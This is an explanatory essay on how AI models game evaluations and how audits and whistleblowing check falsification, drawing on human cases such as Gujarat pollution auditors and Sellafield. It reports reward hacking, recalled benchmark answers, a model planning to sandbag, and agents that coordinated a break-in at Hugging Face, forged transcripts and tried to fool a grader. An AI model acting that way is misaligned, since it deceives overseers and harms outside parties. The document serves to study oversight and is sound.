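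A developer who looked only at the third column would see steady progress. Real training is more complicated, partly because the model also gets better at honest work. If its honest pass rate reached 95%, the shortcut would no longer have an advantage. But on an impossible task, honest work never passes, so training can only reward shortcuts.

Penalties have a limited effect. If every shortcut that a monitor catches gets a score of zero, honest work scores higher on average once the monitor catches more than about 37% of shortcuts. But a shortcut the monitor cannot detect still passes 95% of the time, so training will favour it. Kovařík and colleagues describe a similar result at OpenAI. When the company penalised its o3 model for showing deceptive reasoning, the model eventually learned to hide the signs and continued the behaviour.

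A model can game a test without understanding what it is doing. Kovařík and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that researchers trained with human feedback to grasp an object. It learned to appear to grasp the object, which was easier and satisfied the judges. In another experiment, researchers wanted to weed out digital organisms that copied themselves too fast, so they measured the copying rate in certain episodes. The organisms evolved to copy themselves slowly in those episodes and fast in all the others.

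### Exploiting the grader

In the example, the model exploits the grader by getting a passing score in a way the task's designers did not want. Kovařík and colleagues give two early, harmless cases. OpenAI's o3 "solved" a difficult programming task by disabling the tests, and it hacked its opponent in chess to avoid losing.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Agents are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of METR's report, 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating.

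If an agent passed 50 of 100 such tasks at that rate, about eight of the passes would involve cheating, and its score without them would be about 42. That could be slightly too low, because the agent might have passed some of the eight without cheating. It could also be too high, because the 16% includes only cheating that somebody noticed. The rate is probably lower on easy tasks, where an agent has less to gain from a shortcut.

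### Recalling leaked answers

A model can also pass a test because its training data contained the answers. SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that OpenAI released in August 2024, was for a time the standard test of programming skill. A model has to fix 500 reported faults from public software projects, and hidden tests check each fix. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the test.

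OpenAI found two faults that made each other worse. Its engineers audited 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and judged at least 82 of them (59.4%) to be seriously flawed. The tests for one problem required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a good fix would fail. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required an "edit_only" parameter, which the description did not ask for. In its chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name.

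Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points. The best published score on the whole test had risen 6.0 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Leaked answers could have produced a rise of that size without any improvement in programming skill, but OpenAI did not show that they did.

To see whether other companies' models had the same issue, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each test problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the wording. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much. The examples are convincing, and some match the originals word for word, but OpenAI did not report what share of the problems each model could recall.

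Recall is the least deceptive kind of gaming, since a model can do it without recognising a test. But it shows how flawed tests reward gaming, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass where a better programmer would fail.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Kovařík and colleagues separate general knowledge of how developers train and test models from the ability to recognise a test while it is happening. A model can learn the general knowledge from public writing about AI, but it needs to recognise a test in progress to behave differently there than in ordinary use.

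In a transcript from 2025, Claude 3.7, a model made by Anthropic, recognised a test. It had to answer biology questions, and according to the accompanying documents, a high score would prevent its release. In its written reasoning, the model worked out the correct answers, then planned to submit some wrong ones to stay below a 50% threshold. It next considered that the situation "seems like a test of ethical behavior", and then submitted the correct answers.

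The model planned to sandbag by submitting wrong answers, but dropped the plan after recognising the test. The transcript supports only the conclusion that the model did not sandbag when it suspected someone was checking, whereas a tester who saw only the answers would conclude that it does not sandbag at all. One transcript is not enough to tell how often either behaviour occurs.

Both rates are hard to measure. Counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning may miss cases where it responds to signs of a test without writing about them. To detect sandbagging, a tester can compare a model's scores with and without a reason to fail. Suppose a model answers 80% of 200 biology questions correctly, but only 45% when a notice warns that a high score will block its release. Chance would almost never produce a 35-point drop, so the notice must have affected the answers. But if the model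 recognises biology tests by their format and sandbags with or without the notice, the two scores will be the same and the comparison won't reveal the sandbagging.

A model may also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models accessed other organisations' real systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases among roughly 141,000 transcripts. It later searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from ordinary training and tests, and found no others as serious.

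Later evidence suggests that the false description of the target as a simulated company does not fully explain the behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The model and the exercise were different, so the two rates are not comparable. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its own operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

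### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest known case of evaluation gaming by AI models took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each task identifies a flaw in a program, which an agent must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, but hundreds of them worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

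Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board. The agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on public sale.

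The benchmark was part of the cause. Its designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the named flaw. The agent that set up the main message board had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message.

Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and they could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym, and expected a grader to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. They spent days trying to fool this grader, which OpenAI had never set up. Their mistake was reasonable, because the public version of the benchmark does include such a check, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the copy of the findings on the forum LessWrong.

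The agents divided up the work. Some tried to swap their target programs for easier ones, some tried to find out how the grader worked, and others tried to falsify their own transcripts. Several risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to gather information for the rest. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents sought records of earlier ExploitGym runs that might contain clues about the grader.

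To study the agents' motives, the investigators took 100 that joined during the busiest hour and had an AI model sort the reasons in their chains of thought. Most agents' chains of thought contained several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Resources that the agents could share | 66 |
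| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

In about 60 of the 100, the main motive was to learn about the grader, and in about 30 it was to find solutions or transcripts. The investigators concluded that the agents were mostly trying to understand the scoring rather than steal answers.

That conclusion is less certain than the finding that the agents were trying to cheat. The investigators found the two motives hard to tell apart and did not have time to check the sorting in detail. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as some of the attackers, for most of their analysis, and noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it read. The model might therefore have favoured curiosity about a grader as an explanation, because it sounds more innocent than theft. But both motives concern the score, and neither suggests that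 the agents had anything against Hugging Face.

The agents also falsified records. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%, contained a false entry, in which the agent appeared to run one command but had run another or replaced the output. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of the method, though a careful forgery would have been harder to spot. At least 20% of the agents clearly expressed interest in altering their transcripts, and earlier estimates with looser criteria put the share at about 50%.

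In their reasoning, the agents wrote mostly about deceiving the automatic grader and very rarely about deceiving people. Many also wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

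Reward-based training on tasks with weak graders could explain much of this, but nobody outside OpenAI has tested that explanation for these models. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, and the investigators could not run the internal model because OpenAI had shut it down. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and find out how training and deployment produced the motives behind them.

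### What a passed test proves

The agents at OpenAI misbehaved during a test and left a long written record. A model that behaved well in every test and badly afterwards would be much harder to catch. Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to work out what a test can reveal about such a model. They assume only that it acts as if it were reasoning strategically, not that it is conscious or wants anything.

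In their example, a company runs a programming model on 1,000 tests and will then use it 10,000 times. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is misaligned, which here means it tends to put security holes in the code it writes. The company will release the model only if no test reveals a hole.

The simplest assumption is that a misaligned model adds a hole 1% of the time, whatever the situation. Its chance of passing every test is then

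0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean result is very reassuring.

A strategic model that cannot tell tests from real use will misbehave less often, because a single hole in a test would prevent its release. If it values only the holes it adds after release, it will choose the probability *p* that maximises

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000*p*

The first part is the model's chance of passing, and the second is the expected number of holes it adds if it passes. The product is largest when *p* is 1 in 1,001. The model then has a 37% chance of passing and adds about ten holes on average if it does.

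If the model can recognise every test, it will write secure code in all of them and add any number of holes afterwards. It can also pass every test without recognising any, if some real tasks contain a clue that no test contains, such as a news event that happened after the tests. The model can write secure code until it sees such a clue. The table assumes that 1% of real tasks contain one.

| Misaligned model | Chance of passing all tests | Holes added in 10,000 uses | Chance that a model which passed is misaligned |
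|---|---|---|---|
| Adds holes at a fixed rate of 1% | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004% |
| Cannot tell tests from real use | 37% | 10 | 27% |
| Waits for a clue that it is in real use | 100% | 100 | 50% |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 10,000 | 50% |

In the last two rows, the company still thinks there is a 50% chance of misalignment after testing. A million more tests would not help, because the model would pass those too.

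A high score on a test of ability proves that a model can do something, even if the model knows it is being tested, but a low score doesn't prove that it can't, because the model may be deliberately underperforming ("sandbagging"). These tests can therefore establish that a model is dangerous more easily than they can establish that it is safe. Testers also have to recognise harm, and a model could choose flaws that look like honest mistakes.

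Kovařík and colleagues consider several objections, including one they associate with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, that people should wait for better evidence before worrying about scheming models. They answer that the scheming might go unnoticed and that solutions could take a long time. When they wrote, they knew of no failed test in which an AI's own deception had led to significant harm. The break-in at Hugging Face has weakened the case for waiting, because it shows that models will go to great lengths to game a test. It does not show that any model has hidden its behaviour during tests and then acted differently after release.

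Others think companies will always be able to make tests indistinguishable from real use. They may be right, but a useful benchmark attracts a lot of public discussion online, which later models can learn from. The ExploitGym agents had read the paper about their own test. Some critics think instead that testing will stop working altogether for very capable AI, and that improving it creates a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues think the evidence for this is far from conclusive.

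They also warn against taking their simple models too literally. The table doesn't measure how likely it is that a current model is waiting for a clue, but it does show that a company needs some evidence about evaluation awareness before it can treat a clean test result as reassuring.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk of its own misaligned models causing a catastrophe in its *Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company rated this risk "low" as of 15 July, up from "very low" in February.

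Anthropic argues that its models probably do not have strong abilities that they could use covertly, and that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm. It thinks it very unlikely that it has missed severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally, based partly on experience with earlier models and partly on tests of the current ones. If some misalignment appears only in particular situations, Anthropic expects its safeguards to prevent a catastrophe in most cases.

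Sandbagging could undermine the first of these claims, and evaluation awareness could undermine the tests of behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges in its list of limitations that models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

METR had already raised the second problem in March, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). According to PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, METR generally agreed that catastrophe was unlikely but was concerned that evaluation awareness might weaken the tests of the model's alignment.

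METR's review of the August report appeared on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, again agreed that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

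Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company's comments and did not change its conclusions.

METR had more information when it reviewed another section of the same report in November. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe from automating AI research, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

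## Audits, re-measurement and whistleblowing as checks on falsification

METR judged Anthropic's risk report using evidence that Anthropic supplied. Many industries rely on similar third-party auditors, who report on a company to a regulator or customer. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client. A large experiment with pollution auditors in India measured the effect of this conflict of interest.

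### A trial of honest auditing in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator could strike off an auditor for filing false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years running.

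Audit prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although the measurements and visits for a typical textile factory would have cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and factory owners told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000.

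With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a randomised trial on all 473 factories that needed this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 240 of the factories went on hiring their own auditors. The other 233 had a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
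- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-measurements. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

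Late in the second year, the researchers also had the colleges re-measure pollution at some factories audited under the old system. The auditors of those factories did not know this might happen.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit on re-measurement | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely put within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

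"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the factories under the new one, so the drop did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. That estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the old system, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

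The way the regulator enforced pollution limits probably explains this pattern. It threatened to close a factory, or cut off its power, in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports therefore gave only the dirtiest factories a strong reason to clean up.

The trial cannot show which change mattered most, because every factory in the new system got random assignment, central pay and re-measurement together. There is some evidence about the bonuses, because they started a year later, and reported pollution in the new system then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. But this compares one year with the next, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. An auditor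 who needs the factory's business next year has a reason to be lenient even if somebody rechecks the readings, and an auditor who is paid more but never rechecked could just keep the extra money.

Under both systems, factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their cleaning equipment harder that day, so an honest auditor would accurately record an artificially low pollution reading. Duflo and colleagues also warn that over a longer period the people re-measuring pollution might start to collude with the auditors. They tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per factory and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300.

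### How many records to recheck

Rechecking one reading in five would be expensive at a metals company that tests thousands of samples. A much lower rate can still expose a widespread practice. Suppose an inspector rechecks each record with probability *q*, independently of the others, and a recheck always exposes a false one. A single false record escapes with probability 1 − *q*, so *n* false records all escape with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is

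1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

TEPCO admitted to 16 improper cases in 2002. If each had been one false record and an inspector had rechecked 5% of all records, the chance of finding at least one would have been

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%

At Hamaoka, lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 sets of data. Rechecking only 2% would have given

1 − 0.98²⁰⁸ ≈ 98.5%

| False records | 2% rechecked | 5% rechecked | 20% rechecked |
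|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| 16 | 28% | 56% | 97% |
| 208 | 98.5% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Random rechecks are therefore much better at catching repeated falsification than a single case. When TEPCO's staff faked the start of a broken emergency pump in 1992, they produced one false result, which a random recheck of 2% of results would have missed 49 times out of 50. An inspector can improve the odds by rechecking the most important records more often.

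The formula assumes that a recheck always exposes a false record, which is very optimistic. If a recheck does so only with probability *d*, the chance of catching at least one false record becomes 1 − (1 − *qd*)ⁿ. With 208 false records (*n*), a 2% recheck rate (*q*) and a *d* of 10%, that chance falls from 98.5% to 34%. At Hamaoka, *d* might have been close to zero, because anyone who repeated the company's calculation on the set of waves it submitted would have got the same answer. A recheck has to use something the falsifier did not control, such as the contractor's files or a fresh measurement.

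A measurement cannot always be repeated. A metal sample broken in a strength test cannot be tested again, and the next piece may be slightly stronger or weaker. Pollution also changes from day to day, so an honest auditor's readings in Gujarat would often have differed from the colleges' readings. The trial therefore based the bonuses on each auditor's average error over many readings.

Warning people about a recheck can also make it unreliable. At Y-12, managers told the guards in advance where the mock attackers would strike, so more frequent exercises would have produced more false scores.

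Even a recheck that finds falsification may lead to no action. Finding one false record exposes a wider practice only if somebody then looks for others. Kobe Steel found fabricated data at subsidiaries in 2006 and 2008 but treated the cases as local problems. In Gujarat before the trial, the regulator thought the audits so unreliable that it mostly reviewed them as a formality.

### Repeated measurements at Sellafield

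A regulator can also search for false data without measuring anything again, because invented figures often have patterns that real ones lack. In Gujarat, for example, suspiciously many of the reported dust readings fell just under the legal limit. There were possible innocent explanations, since factories might have cleaned their smoke only as much as the law required, or officials might have set the limit at a level most factories could just meet. The re-measurements ruled out both, because the true readings did not cluster below the limit.

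Copied data are harder to explain away. In the 1990s British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) made mixed oxide (MOX) fuel from plutonium and uranium in a demonstration plant at Sellafield in north-west England. The fuel consists of small ceramic pellets that must fit inside metal tubes, so their diameter matters. A machine measured every pellet, and workers then measured a sample from each lot by hand.

Some workers skipped the second measurement and reused old results. In August 1999, BNFL's quality control staff noticed that the figures for different lots looked too similar. The company told the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the UK regulator, in September. According to a European Parliament resolution (2000), workers admitted to the inspectorate that they had copied earlier data.

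An invented example shows why copied measurements are so easy to spot. Suppose workers measure the diameters of 200 pellets from each lot to the nearest thousandth of a millimetre, and the diameters have a standard deviation of four thousandths. Two unrelated readings will match by chance about 7% of the time. If an inspector compares the lists for two honestly measured lots line by line, about 14 of the 200 pairs should match, with a standard deviation of about 3.6.

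| Readings copied from the earlier lot | Expected matches out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14 |
| 30 | 42 |
| 100 | 107 |
| 200 | 200 |

A worker who copied only 30 readings would still produce a total nearly eight standard deviations above the one expected by chance. Copying from a different point in the list would hide the matches from this comparison, but a computer can search for the same run of figures wherever it starts.

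The method is much less effective against a careful falsifier. A worker who added a small random amount to each copied figure would leave far fewer exact matches, and one who had a computer generate plausible diameters might leave none. The inspector also needs the individual readings, and would have had nothing to compare if BNFL had kept only a note that each lot had passed. Campaigners in Japan who analysed the measurements released there argued that the falsification went beyond copying.

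The inspectorate published its findings on 18 February 2000 and blamed a "systematic management failure" that let various people falsify the records (quoted in Nuclear Engineering International). WSWS (2000), a socialist news site hostile to the company, cites the same findings in reporting that falsification had been practically routine since 1996, involved four of the five shifts and affected the data for 31 lots.

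The inspectorate could not establish a motive, but it pointed to the badly designed workplace, the tedium of the job and a computer system that made the data easy to manipulate. TEPCO's engineers and Malmstrom's officers had schedules and promotions to protect, but workers may also falsify a record just because producing it honestly is boring and seems pointless, especially when a machine has already done the same check.

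Because of that earlier check, the inspectorate concluded that the fuel was safe. But the customer lost confidence, and the first assurances about the fuel turned out to be wrong. In 1999 NEI Magazine reported that none of the fuel that had just arrived in Japan was affected. In May 2000 the minister Helen Liddell acknowledged in the British parliament that four of the affected fuel assemblies were in Japan (Hansard, 2000).

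### American rules on false nuclear records

When the documents are consistent and the data look natural, the only evidence of falsification may be what someone at the plant knows. Tips exposed it at both TEPCO and the Hamaoka plant. In the United States, three sections of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR) are meant to encourage such reports in the nuclear industry.

Section 50.9 requires owners to make the information they give the NRC, and the records the rules require them to keep, "complete and accurate in all material respects". Because the information must be complete, the requirement covers an inspector who leaves a crack off the form. An owner who learns of something with significant implications for public safety must also tell the NRC within two working days.

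Section 50.5 bars individuals, including contractors' staff, from deliberately causing a breach of the rules or knowingly submitting information that is incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to the NRC. This applies even if they submit it only to their employer, so if an engineer alters a test result before giving it to a manager, both the engineer and the company can face a penalty.

Section 50.7 forbids employers to dismiss or otherwise punish people for raising safety concerns. An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the Department of Labor, normally within 180 days, and may get the job back with lost pay.

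Under rules like these, Japan's regulator would probably have had a stronger case against TEPCO in 2002. But the word "material" would allow an American engineer to claim, as TEPCO's staff did, that a harmless crack did not need reporting.

### Allegation counts and the warning at Palisades

The NRC calls a report of possible wrongdoing or unsafe conditions an allegation until it establishes whether the claim is true. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* gives the number of allegations from each site's current and former employees, its contractors and anonymous sources. The 2026 figures run to September.

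| Site | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Saint Lucie | 5 | 4 | 21 | 3 | 2 |
| Quad Cities | 1 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Vogtle, new reactors | 29 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Diablo Canyon | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Small counts vary a lot by chance. If a typical site receives an average of three allegations a year, and they arrive independently, it has about a 1.2% chance of receiving eight or more in one year. Among the 56 entries in the table of operating reactors, at least one would reach that count in about half of all years. A count of 12 or more would occur by chance at any of them only about once in 250 years, so the rise at Palisades almost certainly has another cause.

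A high number of allegations can have several causes, and the number alone is not enough to identify them. More people may be working at the site, which probably explains part of the high figure at Vogtle in 2022, when its two new reactors were not yet in commercial operation. One dispute can produce several allegations. Staff may have more to complain about, or they may have lost faith in their managers and started going to the regulator instead.

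A low count of allegations is just as ambiguous. The NRC would receive four allegations from a plant with 40 serious problems where frightened staff report one in ten, and four from a plant with five serious problems where staff report four out of five. To tell the plants apart, it would have to inspect the equipment or ask staff whether they feel able to speak up.

In July 2026, NRC inspectors began interviewing staff and reading documents at Palisades, a Michigan plant that its owner, Holtec, is preparing to restart. According to the NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), a letter to Holtec dated 13 October, most personnel felt free to raise safety concerns, but the supply chain and quality assurance departments had a "chilled work environment", meaning that fear of retaliation made people hesitate to report problems.

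This is worrying in the supply chain and quality assurance departments because someone who came across a false certificate at Palisades would probably work in one of them. Supply chain staff deal with the companies that provide parts, and quality assurance staff took part in the falsification at Kobe Steel. The NRC did not report any falsification at Palisades and found no violations.

The letter also suggests that internal reporting systems can collect warnings without solving the problem. Holtec's managers already had information about the poor atmosphere from the plant's own programmes for recording faults and employees' concerns, but their response had not worked. The NRC asked Holtec to tell the workforce about the letter and, within 30 days, to send a plan for an evaluation by an independent organisation. Holtec must also explain how it will check other departments for the same problem.

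The NRC (2026) announced this as a "chilling effect letter" but did not stop the restart of the Palisades reactor, arguing that independent verification and supervision of the work still protected the plant. Combs (2026) reports in *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* that the NRC will also let Holtec retrieve a fuel assembly that had tipped over.

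Palisades had similar trouble under its previous owner, Entergy. Michigan Public (2014) reported that some members of the security department believed the company had dismissed two supervisors for persistently raising concerns. A manager denied that anyone was losing their job for this, but admitted that the department had a "fundamental" communication problem. The NRC recorded only one allegation from the site in each of 2022 and 2023, but those figures alone cannot show whether the trouble had ended.

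### Outside assessors at AI companies

AI companies have recently begun letting outside assessors work on their premises. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who use Anthropic's equipment and offices. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture.

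Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require redactions. For METR's November review, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material.

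Such access can reveal what a company leaves out of its public reports. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined a risk report from February, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR tried to mark where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions, so readers could tell which conclusions they had to take on trust.

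OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. The team will study training, tests and the use of models inside the company. Apollo may explain publicly how OpenAI's conditions limited its work.

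Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published the most detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Over six weeks, starting in early December, Transluce's staff assess whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. They can read models' unedited chains of thought and records of earlier tests. They can ask for more material, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it.

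| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Anthropic's criteria rule out financial dependence; it provides equipment and offices | Transluce accepts no payment; OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce publishes, but nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
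| Disclosure of limits | METR can disclose redactions and whether they mattered | Transluce can disclose refused requests and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the foundation above the company, will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. This gives some protection against a damaging result disappearing entirely. But the ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction, since most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were copies of a model OpenAI had never planned to release.

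Critics think OpenAI has fallen short of the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary step but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment.

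These arrangements avoid the worst feature of Gujarat's old system, which in effect let a factory buy a clean report. But as in Gujarat, the company still chooses its assessors and controls much of what they see. Transluce also has some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because it hopes to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 and the details are still to be agreed. Its right to report refused requests discourages OpenAI from refusing too many, since that would look as if the company had something to hide.

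Audits face a more basic difficulty when there is no agreed way to measure the risk. In Gujarat, the colleges could repeat an auditor's measurement in the same place with the same technology, and both knew the legal limit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is getting ahead of the science. The companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

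Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants companies to make the evidence public so that researchers can develop standards. Publication would also make it easier to detect falsification statistically, as it did with the readings from Sellafield. But companies justify using assessors by arguing that some of the evidence would help malicious people or competitors. That argument is reasonable for details of dangerous abilities, but weaker for the results of tests for deception.

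### California's ban on false safety statements

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which came into force in January 2026, goes further than voluntary arrangements. It forbids developers of the most powerful AI models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models or about how they manage those risks. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead people about whether they follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

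SB 53 resembles the nuclear rules but is narrower. Its ban on false statements applies to companies, whereas section 50.5 also covers the individual who falsifies a record. It mainly protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a programmer on another team who noticed a rigged test might not qualify. The largest developers must also give those employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally and keep them informed about what happens next.

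The law does not require an outside audit, so the attorney general may have to rely on employees, assessors or incidents to learn that a statement is false. It also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This is fair to developers who make honest mistakes. But if a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities and the developer reasonably believes the score, the developer can publish a wrong result without breaking the ban.

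## Whether a test-gaming AI model resembles a dishonest employee

If an AI model deliberately underperforms on a test and its developer publishes the false score, the developer is in much the same position as Chubu Electric's president in 2025, who was misled by the department responsible for the earthquake data. Some researchers want organisations to guard against AI models with the methods they already use on untrustworthy staff. Those methods will work only if models respond to them roughly as people do, or if the methods don't depend on how the person or model responds.

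### A proposal to extend insider-risk programmes

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a June 2026 memorandum by Pistillo, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, proposed that the US government extend its insider-risk programmes to AI models. In its summary of US policy, an insider risk requires only authorised access and actions that could damage national security.

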